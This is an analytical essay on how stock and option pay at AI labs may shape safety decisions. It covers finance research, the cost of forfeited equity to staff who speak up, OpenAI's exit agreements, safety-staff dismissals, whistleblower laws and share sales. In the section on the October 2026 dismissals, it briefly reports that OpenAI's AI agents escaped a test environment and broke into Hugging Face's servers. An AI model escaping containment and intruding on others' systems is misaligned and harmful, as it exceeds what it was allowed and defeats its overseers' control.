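If bank CEOs took risks because shareholders wanted them to, stock pay may have worked as intended and still harmed the public. Deposit insurance covers part of the losses when a bank fails, and the premiums did not fully reflect each bank's risks, so shareholders could gain from gambles whose losses fell partly on others. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite earlier research suggesting that tying a CEO's wealth more closely to the share price could increase the danger to the financial system. The nearest equivalent in an AI lab is harm to outsiders that the company never has to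 pay for.

### Studies that isolate the effect of options

A board that wants fast growth may hire a bold chief executive and grant him many options. The company will then take more risks, but the options may not be the reason. Researchers have therefore looked for changes in option pay, or in the dangers a company faces, that the chief executive did not choose.

*How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) studies changes in option pay that result from how boards schedule grants. It uses data on the chief executives of about 1,500 large and medium-sized listed companies from 1992 to 2010. Some boards set option pay for several years at a time, most often two. A fixed-value plan grants options worth the same amount each year, and that amount tends to jump when a new plan begins. A fixed-number plan grants the same number of options each year, so the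 grant is worth more if the share price has risen.

Shue and Townsend studied chief executives on fixed-value plans and compared years when a new plan was due with other years. They used the length of the previous plan to predict when the next was due. The value of new options grew by about 15% more in the years when a new plan was due.

They also compared chief executives on fixed-number and fixed-value plans when share prices rose across an industry, which no single executive controls. Suppose an executive receives 28,128 options worth $1 million and the share price then rises by 20%. Under a fixed-number plan, the next grant will again be 28,128 options, now worth $1.2 million. Under a fixed-value plan, it will still be worth $1 million.

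Both comparisons produced similar results. Granting 10% more options raised the volatility of the company's shares, meaning the typical size of their price swings, by 2.8% to 4.2%. A company with volatility of 30% a year would rise to about 31%. Nearly half of the increase came from extra borrowing, which makes shares swing more even if the business doesn't change. The effect on investment was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect on volatility was about twice as large in finance and high technology as elsewhere, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

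Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, criticized an earlier version of Shue and Townsend's work for assuming that boards choose the type and length of a plan without regard to its consequences. Shue and Townsend reply that their two comparisons rest on different assumptions, so a flaw in one should not produce the same result in the other. They also found that in years when the same chief executives were on neither kind of plan, the two groups responded alike to rising share prices in their industry, which supports the claim that the options caused the difference in behavior.

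Gormley and colleagues studied a sudden change in companies' risk instead of a change in pay. Workers at these companies had already been exposed to a chemical when scientists identified it as a cause of cancer, so the companies faced possible lawsuits and costly regulation. Gormley and Matsa had earlier estimated the typical potential liability at about 5% of a company's assets, enough to make financial distress thirty times as likely for the median company.

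The discovery was a surprise, so chief executives' existing pay could not have been designed for it. Chief executives whose pay depended more on options did less to reduce their companies' risk over the next three years. They cut debt and research spending less, built up less cash, and were less likely to buy companies in other lines of business. The variance of the average exposed company's share returns rose after the discovery, and the increase was 50% larger where the chief executive's pay was one standard deviation more option-like.

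Of the financial studies, this one comes closest to examining a safety decision, since the chief executives were responding to news that their companies might have harmed people. But Gormley and colleagues measured how the companies protected their finances, and a chief executive who built up cash against lawsuits may have done nothing for the workers. Boards also don't assign options at random, so executives with many options may have differed in other ways, although the result held up when the researchers controlled for age, time in the job and several other differences.

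The main evidence against an effect of options on risk-taking comes from a change in accounting. Until the end of 2005, American companies could usually grant options at the current share price without reporting any expense. A new rule, FAS 123R, then required them to report the options' value as an expense. *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) found that options then fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay, and that the companies facing the largest new expenses cut options most. If options had been driving risk-taking, risk should have fallen too, but the paper found little sign that it did.

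This test is weaker than it looks. Companies replaced options with bonuses, restricted stock and long-term awards, and Shue and Townsend point out that much of the new stock worked like an option, paying nothing below a performance threshold and more above it. The rule also applied to every company at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare against. Companies also expected the rule, and according to Gormley and colleagues, more than a hundred had begun voluntarily reporting the cost of options as early as 2002.

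*The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* used the same rule but compared groups of oil and gas companies. After the change, companies that had paid their chief executives in options sharply increased their hedging, or protection against price swings, relative to companies that had not used options and companies that had already been reporting the cost. The better-controlled comparisons therefore suggest that options do make chief executives take more financial risk, though Shue and Townsend estimate that the effect is modest.

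### Product recalls

Financial risk-taking does not necessarily endanger customers. A company that borrows more to buy back its shares becomes riskier for its owners without making its products more dangerous. *Swinging for the fences* provides somewhat closer evidence of carelessness because it examines the outcomes of large bets. Chief executives with many stock options invested more and produced more extreme results, with more big losses than big gains. If options had only made them more willing to take evenly balanced gambles, big gains should have been about as common as big losses.

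Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, tested the link between pay and physical safety by comparing chief executives' option pay with their companies' product recalls. Companies that relied more on options to pay their chief executives had more recalls. The researchers argue that options reward success more than they punish failure, so chief executives give less attention to what could go wrong. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives.

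This finding is also a correlation. Companies that grant many options may launch more new products, which are more likely to have undiscovered faults. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, since a careful company may quickly recall a suspect product that a careless one would leave on sale. Still, this is the most relevant evidence on chief executives, because a recall usually results from many small decisions about testing and quality that the chief executive influences but doesn't make personally. OpenAI and Anthropic are both led by co-founders, so if the pattern held at AI labs, options would affect their leaders less than they would a hired chief executive.

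### Ordinary staff

Hochberg and Lindsey (2010), in *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, found that companies later had better operating results when employees below executive level had stronger incentives from their stock options. They used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of the options from other differences between companies. The result conflicts with the reasoning about pivotal probability, which implies that equity should barely change how an ordinary employee works.

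The effect appeared mainly in companies with fewer employees, companies with strong growth prospects, and companies that gave options to most staff. This fits the theory that people who share in a company's success cooperate more and monitor one another's work. An employee who would ignore a tiny change in her own wealth may still care a lot if her colleagues think she is costing everyone money.

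Such pressure could help or harm safety. Colleagues with equity might stop someone from skipping a test that protects the product, or they might push an evaluator who wants to delay a launch to give in. Hochberg and Lindsey measured business results, so their study cannot show which is more common. Anthropic and OpenAI have strong growth prospects and grant equity widely, but they employ thousands of people, and the effect was weaker in larger companies.

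Chang, Fu, Low and colleagues (2015) studied something closer to a lab's work in *Non-Executive Employee Stock Options and Corporate Innovation*. They found that companies that gave ordinary employees more options innovated more, as measured by patents. The link was stronger where employees mattered more to innovation and where the options had longer to run. It arose mainly because options encourage risk-taking, and less because they reward better performance.

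That result suggests that the shape of an option's payoff can influence even employees who have no power over the company's debts or acquisitions. But Chang and colleagues studied a useful kind of risk. When a research project fails, the company usually loses some time and money, whereas releasing an unsafe model can injure people who never agreed to the risk. A researcher may be willing to try ideas that will probably fail and still insist on thorough testing before a release.

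But Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no link between a bank's results in the crisis and the incentives of its four highest-paid executives below the chief executive. These executives had less at stake than the chief executive and probably less control over the bank's strategy. The study did not cover traders or loan officers.

### Applying the evidence to lab researchers

Some lab employees have as much wealth at stake as the bank chiefs did. The median bank chief held equity worth $35.6 million at the end of 2006. Anthropic's average of $43.9 million per employee is of the same order of magnitude, even after allowing for unvested awards and twenty years of inflation.

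Chief executives differ from risk evaluators at AI labs mostly in the power that goes with their wealth. A chief executive can borrow, buy another company or change the whole strategy, and nearly half of the effect that Shue and Townsend measured came from borrowing. None of these studies measured decisions like a risk evaluator's, so their estimates cannot be used to predict how much an equity grant would change an evaluator's work. They apply better to the few senior people who approve releases.

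The type of equity also matters. Shue and Townsend's results concern new options granted at the current share price. The effect was three to five times as large when the new options were a large share of all the options a chief executive held as when they were a small share. By analogy, new options should influence a recent hire more than a colleague who already has many. We can infer little from this evidence about restricted stock units or old options with very low exercise prices, which behave much like shares.

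For people with those holdings, the bank study is the better comparison, and it weakens the case that equity makes staff careful. Bank CEOs had strong financial reasons to avoid a collapse, yet those with the most to lose did no better at avoiding it. An AI researcher with a large holding could similarly misjudge an unfamiliar danger, and owning more equity would not correct the mistake. However, she may know far more about the model she is testing than a bank CEO knew about the bank's loans.

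A lab that decided its staff's wealth depended too much on the share price could not change this quickly. After the cancer discoveries, boards immediately made new pay less sensitive to the share price, but Gormley and colleagues found that chief executives' total holdings took three to five years to become significantly less sensitive. Many lab employees likewise hold equity from earlier years, which smaller future grants would not reduce.

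## Unvested equity and the cost of speaking up or leaving

An employee who leaves a company, by choice or not, forfeits her unvested equity. If the company dismisses her for objecting to a release, she loses this equity even if it then releases the model on schedule. Her objection costs her money through the share price only if it delays the release.

Suppose an engineer has $4 million of unvested equity and wants to share a safety concern outside the company. She thinks there is a 20% chance that her employer will dismiss her for it. Her expected cost of speaking up is 20% of $4 million, or $800,000. In general, the expected cost is qU, where q is the chance of dismissal and U is the unvested equity.

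This formula does not include the pivotal probability. Using the earlier values for the cost of delay and the risk of an accident, an engineer with a $4 million stake and a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the decision gains $100 on average by pressing for release, while the threat of forfeiture is 8,000 times as large.

The 20% is invented, but $4 million is plausible. At the offer price, Anthropic employees' unvested restricted stock units averaged about $16 million per person, although the holdings are probably very unequal.

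Voters in Feddersen and colleagues' theory give up little by following their conscience, but the engineer can lose her job and forfeit $800,000 by objecting, even if her objection changes nothing. If she cares only about results and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the release, speaking up is worth losing $800,000 only if she values stopping it at more than $800 million. With a 1 in 10 chance, the figure is $8 million. If she feels bound to speak whatever happens, she only has to decide whether she can bear the loss.

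The cost also depends on what she does. The chances in this table are assumptions, except that resigning always forfeits the unvested equity.

| What the engineer does | Chance of losing her job | Expected cost with $4 million unvested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects in a meeting | 1% | $40,000 |
| Writes to the board over her managers' heads | 5% | $200,000 |
| Shares her concern outside the company | 20% | $800,000 |
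| Resigns in protest | 100% | $4,000,000 |

The expected cost may be lower than $800,000, because labs compete for researchers and a new employer may replace some of what she lost. If a rival gave her $3 million of equity on similar terms, the expected cost of sharing her concern would fall to $200,000. But the risk may feel worse than losing $800,000 if the equity is most of her wealth. If each halving of wealth hurts equally, as assumed earlier, someone with $1 million in other assets would find a 20% chance of losing the $4 million as bad as a certain loss of about $1.4 million.

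Vesting also gives her a reason to wait. If the $4 million vests evenly over two years, in six months she will have $3 million unvested and the expected cost of speaking will be $600,000. Waiting therefore lowers her expected cost by $200,000, but the company may already have released the model by then. If she receives a new grant every year, the cost may never fall very far.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

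Until May 2024, OpenAI's departing staff could lose vested equity too. OpenAI's (2024) exit letter gave anyone with vested units 60 days to sign a release or lose those units. Employees who signed kept their vested units but received nothing more.

The release indefinitely barred signers from making disparaging statements in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. They also had to keep its terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser and close family. If OpenAI established a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. Signers also gave up claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed.

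Signers could still give information to government agencies, but they gave up any right to money if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. They also could not freely criticize the company to journalists, other researchers or the public. In one respect, these terms made vested equity less secure than unvested equity normally is, because unvested equity becomes safe over time if an employee stays, while a former employee who signed risked losing her units for as long as she held them.

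Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. In a forum thread that simeon_c started to raise money for him, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Time reported that the equity was worth about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had at most about $350,000 left. Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain free to criticize the company, though he did not yet know what he would say and was somewhat afraid of media attention. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

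He was willing to lose most of his wealth to stay free to speak, but we can't infer from his refusal how many others signed and then kept quiet. The secrecy clause made that almost impossible to judge from outside, since a former employee who said nothing might have been content or might have been protecting her equity.

Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. Sam Altman apologized and said he had not known about the threat to equity, but Gizmodo reported that leaked documents bearing the signatures of Altman and other executives cast doubt on this. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI told former employees on May 23 that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork and released former staff from them, except where the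 obligation was mutual.

If OpenAI had never canceled anyone's vested units, the agreements worked only because employees feared it might. An employee deciding whether to speak relies on her own estimate of q, which a threat can raise even if the company never carries it out.

Former employees still depended financially on the company after the reversal. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity, which he could not yet sell, was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he worried about what would happen to it. He had left to start his own company and faced no threat of forfeiture, but his wealth still depended on how well OpenAI did.

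In June 2024, Kokotajlo helped organize an open letter calling for more transparency from AI companies and stronger whistleblower protection. Former OpenAI employees such as William Saunders and Jacob Hilton signed by name. The NZ Herald reported that, according to Kokotajlo, several current employees endorsed the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. This fits the forfeiture calculation, since people who had left had no unvested equity to lose. But current employees also had salaries, colleagues and projects to protect, so the pattern does not show how much equity mattered.

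### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he was worried about AI safety. He had worked there for four months, and staff had to stay for six before any of their equity vested, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). By the time Mills interviewed him, his public statement that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade had more than 115 million views.

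If the grant followed the usual four-year schedule, waiting two more months would have let him keep only the one-eighth that vested at six months. He would still have forfeited the other seven-eighths, so most of his sacrifice came from leaving at all. Anthropic's six-month cliff gave him a financial reason only to delay his resignation, and he did not wait.

Because Coxon kept no equity in Anthropic, his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing for the company. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and in principle could gain if customers moved there from Anthropic. But he warned about the whole industry, and a loss of confidence in AI or new regulation of all the labs would probably reduce the value of that equity. It is therefore hard to explain his resignation as an attempt to profit.

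The OpenAI equity may also have made it easier for him to leave, because he had wealth that Anthropic could not take away. He has not said how much it was worth or whether it affected his decision. Mills contrasts him with researchers at other companies, particularly Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to do so later. Many of the laws discussed below protect people who report a violation or a specific danger, so they may not cover a general warning about where an industry is heading.

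### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Coxon and Kokotajlo chose to leave, but OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety there. The dismissals became public on October 1, 2026.

The dispute concerns what they were allowed to share and with whom. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Balesni also worked on the investigation and was trying to get rival companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring.

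In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow the rules in place at the time. They also write that Balesni had kept senior people informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When Wang no longer needed access, she asked the company to remove it, but the company did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press.

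OpenAI gives a different account, saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR.

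Outsiders cannot settle this from what either side has published. OpenAI has not identified the information it believes the researchers mishandled, and the researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct favorably. A company can have good reasons to keep evidence about employees private, but only OpenAI could show that it would also have dismissed people whose reasons for doing the same things had nothing to do with safety.

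Korbak and colleagues do not mention their equity in the letter, and its size is not public. An employee who is dismissed normally forfeits any unvested equity. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025. Anyone who joined that year would have worked there for at most 21 months by October 1, 2026, so on a four-year schedule at least 56% of their first grant would still have been unvested. At the company's average stock pay of about $1.5 million a year, the unvested part would be worth about $3.4 million before any change in the share price. This figure is for an average employee and is not an estimate of what any of the three lost.

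The dismissals may have affected many other staff by making them think their own dismissal is more likely. Korbak and colleagues argue that staff can no longer tell what is allowed. Suppose a colleague with $4 million in unvested equity used to think that talking to METR carried a 5% risk of dismissal and now thinks the risk is 20%. Her expected cost has risen from $200,000 to $800,000, although her pay has not changed. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. A clear public rule would limit the effect, because staff could then raise concerns without risking a violation.

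### What studies of whistleblowers found

Research from other industries gives some support to the idea that equity keeps staff quiet. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied American companies accused of misreporting their finances. While misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees more stock options than similar companies did, and more than they themselves granted in other years. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower accusations.

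The study interprets this as evidence that managers used options to discourage staff from speaking. The findings fit that explanation but do not prove it, because a company that overstates its profits often looks as if it is growing fast, and fast-growing companies tend to grant many options anyway. The study also cannot separate the effect of forfeiture from that of a falling share price. Exposing a fraud can make the share price collapse, which could leave recent options worthless even if the whistleblower kept her job. A lab employee's warning is less likely to lower the share price that much, so the result may apply to labs mainly through the fear of dismissal.

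*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who had exposed alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees were among the most important sources, along with the media and industry regulators, while investors and the main securities regulator played smaller parts than many people expected. Most of the identified employees suffered for it at work. In health care, a law often lets employees sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, and they exposed a larger share of the frauds there than in other industries. Health care differs in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that a reward can partly offset the harm employees risk by speaking up.

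Neither study covered physical danger or AI. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied a wider range of cases to work out how a government office for AI whistleblowers should operate. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to record what had motivated each whistleblower and what had held them back.

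At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and 27% had a financial one. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly. These figures are ranges because the sources were unclear in some cases. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of at least 17%.

Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation made whistleblowers hesitate in at least 13 of the 30 cases, while worry about the report's effect on the organization did so in only two. This fits the calculation in which an employee's personal loss from speaking up matters far more than the effect on the company. However, 43% of the cases involved government bodies, which have no share price, and Beri and Baker asked about any effect on the organization, not just a financial one.

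The 20% chance of dismissal in the engineer's case falls within the range for this sample, but that does not make it a good estimate for an AI lab. Beri and Baker chose from famous cases, which may involve unusually harsh retaliation. Their sample contains only people who reported wrongdoing and succeeded in drawing attention to it. It leaves out anyone who stayed silent to protect their pay, so we cannot infer from the 87% with moral motives how often pay keeps people silent. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had said nothing, but found too little to publish as data.

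Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organization, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside. Doubt that anyone would act also held back at least 40%. A company that responds seriously to internal reports may therefore spare its staff the greater danger of reporting outside.

### Limits on exit agreements

A ban on exit terms that penalize criticism would directly address OpenAI's 2024 agreements. Former employees could speak without risking equity they had already earned. Companies could still use confidentiality and defamation law against anyone who published trade secrets or deliberate falsehoods. OpenAI has largely adopted such a rule, but it can change its own policy, and its exception for mutual agreements leaves some people bound.

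The ban would have to cover indirect penalties too. Vox's report, which North County Cruisers reposted, described terms that gave OpenAI power over whether former staff could sell their equity. If a company can stop critics from selling, it can punish them without canceling any of their equity. Even a complete ban would not cover unvested equity, so it would not have reduced what Coxon forfeited or what the three researchers stood to lose.

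### Protection from retaliation

Laws against retaliation are meant to make dismissal less likely or to make the employer pay for it afterward. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, recommended clear whistleblower protections as one way to learn more than companies choose to publish. California passed SB 53 a few months later, and the law took effect in January 2026.

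SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of a critical safety incident. They may report to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The report must concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Their employers may not punish them for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

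Most risk evaluators should qualify, but an engineer who trains models may not, even if she discovers the same danger. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider group of workers who report suspected illegal conduct, but a frightening test result may not involve any. Anonymity also gives little protection to the only person who ran a test, because her managers will know who reported the result.

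SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts would have had a limited effect on OpenAI's exit agreements. The 2024 release already allowed signers to give information to government agencies. Signers risked their equity if they criticized the company publicly, and SB 53 does not protect such criticism.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would go further. As introduced, it would cover employees and contractors generally, including those who report a serious danger to public safety that breaks no existing law. They could report to regulators, to Congress or inside the company. Someone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, double back pay and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration, which OpenAI's 2024 release required.

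The size of an award would depend heavily on how courts treated lost equity. If double back pay covered only salary, an employee who earned $400,000 a year and won her case after two years would receive $1.6 million, less than half of the $4 million in equity she had forfeited. Reinstatement would let her equity resume vesting, but she would have to return to an employer that had dismissed her, and the company might have released the model long before then.

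In the forfeiture calculation, a law that led companies to dismiss half as many people for speaking up would reduce the engineer's expected cost from $800,000 to $400,000. If half of those still dismissed could also recover everything they had lost, the expected cost would fall to $200,000. These fractions are guesses, and both depend on employees believing that the law will work.

### Paying people who report violations

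Rewards give employees something to gain for speaking up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Beri and Baker recommend a similar system for AI, possibly with higher percentages because AI staff may give up very lucrative careers. They cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing.

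A reward set as a percentage of the penalty is only useful if the penalty is large. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her report will lead to a penalty. She would compare her expected reward, shown in the table, with an expected cost of $800,000.

| Penalty | Expected reward at 10% | Expected reward at 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| $100 million | $1 million | $3 million |
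| $1 billion | $10 million | $30 million |

SB 53 allows a penalty of no more than $1 million per violation and offers whistleblowers no reward. If California added one at the SEC's rates, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 for a single violation, even if the penalty were certain. Beri and Baker's proposal therefore depends on much larger penalties, which they also recommend so that companies cannot profit from breaking the law.

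Whistleblower rewards can be very uncertain. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. At that rate, a 30% share of a $1 billion penalty would be worth only about $560,000 on average. A well-informed insider would have a much better chance than these totals imply, because many tips were no doubt worthless and most awards relate to reports from earlier years.

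Critics also worry that rewards will attract false reports or weaken people's moral motives. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm if the office rejects them, since companies still gain by obeying the law. But the SEC's whistleblower office has only 30 to 50 staff by their account, and an AI office would need people who could judge technical claims. They find the experiments on moral motives inconclusive. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical industry whistleblowers who gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they could have received 15% to 25% of the money recovered.

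It is harder to decide whether risk evaluators should qualify for the reward, because finding danger is already their job. Beri and Baker suggest that people such as auditors, who have other incentives to report, might not need the same reward. Evaluators do similar work to auditors, but their employer pays them and can make them forfeit millions. Excluding them would deny the reward to some of the people best placed to know about a violation.

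Rewards are paid from penalties for violations, so they also don't help staff who warn about lawful conduct. Coxon reported no violation, and Kokotajlo had not decided what he wanted to say when he gave up his equity. People who signed OpenAI's 2024 release also gave up money from claims that agencies pursued for them. A company might argue that a similar clause covered rewards, so a new law would need to void such waivers.

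### Telling private safety groups

The October dismissals involved METR and other outside safety groups, and the law generally does not protect employees who share information with them. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on AI law, explains that California's whistleblower laws protect disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private organizations or the press. He thinks the laws probably shouldn't cover those disclosures. Bullock spoke before the researchers published their letter and withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss them.

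Existing laws favor disclosure to government agencies because those agencies can investigate and impose penalties, and the law can make them keep what they learn confidential. If the law protected disclosure to any private safety group, a competitor or a foreign government could set one up to obtain secrets. A careless disclosure could also cause harm, because details of a model's design might help people build or attack dangerous systems. An employee who wants to warn about a danger can report it to the authorities instead.

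The first argument for protection is that those government authorities may not understand a technical warning, or may respond only after the company has released the model. METR and similar groups have the expertise to test whether an employee is right. Korbak and colleagues argue that safety staff need to work closely with outside experts because no lab can solve these problems alone. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, adds that a company left to police itself can decide how much outsiders learn. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but independent investigators have found incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed.

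Protecting only disclosures to evaluators whom a company has already admitted would meet most of the objections. These evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements, and the company already trusts them with sensitive information. The law could protect employees who give them truthful safety information relevant to the evaluators' work, and still let the company dismiss anyone who passes on unrelated secrets. Based on the published accounts, such a rule might have covered Korbak's communications with METR. It would probably not have covered Balesni's wider work with other companies, and it would not have applied to Wang's access to an executive's email.

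A company could avoid this rule by admitting no evaluators, or by choosing only compliant ones. Lawmakers could prevent that by approving a list of evaluators and requiring the largest developers to work with at least one of them. They would also have to define the protection's limits clearly, since an employee with $4 million in unvested equity is unlikely to rely on it if she will learn those limits only after she is fired.

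## Tender offers, stock market listings and the timing of safety decisions

An employee owns her vested equity but usually cannot sell it until her company arranges a sale or lists its shares on a stock exchange. The timing of these events matters for safety because a postponed launch or an alarming test result may cost her the most just before she sells.

### How a tender offer works

In a tender offer, investors or the company offer to buy shares from staff at a fixed price before a deadline. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) describes the terms of one such offer, in which the Japanese investor SoftBank bought OpenAI shares in December 2024.

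The company and the main buyer normally agree on the price, often taking it from the latest funding round. SoftBank offered $210 a share, in line with the $157 billion valuation investors had given OpenAI that October. Staff could sell at that price or keep their shares.

OpenAI also limited sales to people who had received their stock units more than two years earlier, a group of about 400 current and former employees. The company had more than 2,000 employees at the time, so at least four in five of them could not sell any.

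Each person could sell up to $10 million of vested OpenAI stock. SoftBank was willing to buy $1.6 billion in total, but the eligible stock was worth $2 billion. Current employees had priority up to the full $10 million, while OpenAI's rules assured former employees of only $2 million. If everyone had tried to sell all their eligible stock, $400 million would have gone unsold, all of it belonging to former employees.

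These rules gave an employee who wanted to resign in protest that December a reason to wait. Leaving before the sale could have cut the amount she was sure of selling from $10 million to $2 million. She would have kept any unsold shares, and might still have sold all her shares if others sold less. OpenAI's earlier sales had worse terms for people who left, penalizing former employees who had joined competitors, according to Goldman.

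US rules require a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, and bad news can arrive during that time. Because the price is fixed, a minor setback may change nothing, but after a serious one the buyers may withdraw or insist on paying less. The sellers are then left with less valuable shares that they cannot sell until the next offer.

Suppose an engineer has $10 million of shares in a sale that closes in two weeks. To her, keeping the shares for another year is worth the same as $7 million in cash now, so a canceled sale would cost her the equivalent of $3 million. If announcing a safety problem now would raise the chance of cancellation by 5 percentage points, it would cost her $150,000 on average. She avoids that cost if the company waits until the sale has closed.

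A company that hides an important problem from people buying its shares may be committing fraud, even if it is unlisted. This legal risk discourages concealment, but less so when a test result is ambiguous, because staff can honestly say it needs more work.

### The record of sales

Wilson counts at least eight share sales at OpenAI in the five years to June 2026, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. The table shows the main ones with published terms.

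| Date | Buyer | OpenAI's valuation | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned in late 2023 | Investors led by Thrive Capital | $86 billion | $1 billion, possibly more |
| December 2024 | SoftBank | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion |
| By August 2025 | SoftBank | $300 billion | $1 billion |
| October 2025 | Thrive, SoftBank and others | About $500 billion | $6.6 billion |
| August 2026 | OpenAI itself | $852 billion | About $7 billion |

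More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares in October 2025. About 75 of them sold the maximum, which the company had raised to $30 million, and together they received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The others averaged roughly $8 million each.

While the talks were still under way, Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported that sellers needed to have spent two years at the company and that OpenAI's investors could not take part. Clark also reported the separate sale to SoftBank at a $300 billion valuation. Going by the valuations, anyone who sold in that deal received about 40% less per share than they would have in October.

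The 2026 purchase brought the total spent on shares from OpenAI's staff to more than $16 billion. Сарычева writes in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд* that the company's stock market listing may slip to 2027. If it does, tender offers will remain the main way for its employees to turn equity into cash.

Anthropic has held fewer sales. Wilson reports a first buyback in May 2025, after investors had valued the company at $58 billion, and another sale in early 2026, after a funding round valued it at $350 billion. An employee who waited for the second sale could expect several times as much per share. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed in June 2026 at $135 a share, valuing it at $1.77 trillion.

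### How a listing and its lock-up work

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Its banks ask investors how much they would buy and at what price, and the company then sets an offer price. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing on June 1, 2026. In November it proposed a range of $70 to $78 a share, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), before settling on $83.

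If important bad news arrives before the offering, the company has to disclose it to investors and may have to cut the price or postpone the offering. Once trading begins, the share price can change within minutes of news.

Existing shareholders sometimes sell in the offering itself. In Anthropic's offering they sold 23.6 million shares, worth nearly $2 billion, but these were only 2% of the shares on offer. In the SpaceX listing they sold none. Most employees have to wait for the end of a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period, which prevents many shares from being sold at once and pushing down the price. A lock-up customarily lasts 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

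Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. On the first trading day, November 19, employees and other insiders, excluding the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares, about 10% of their locked-up holdings, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Up to 303 million more can be sold from each of December 15 and January 5, and up to 353 million more from each of January 19 and February 2. Another 1.7 billion can be sold from the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. The releases after the first day also include shares that do not belong to staff.

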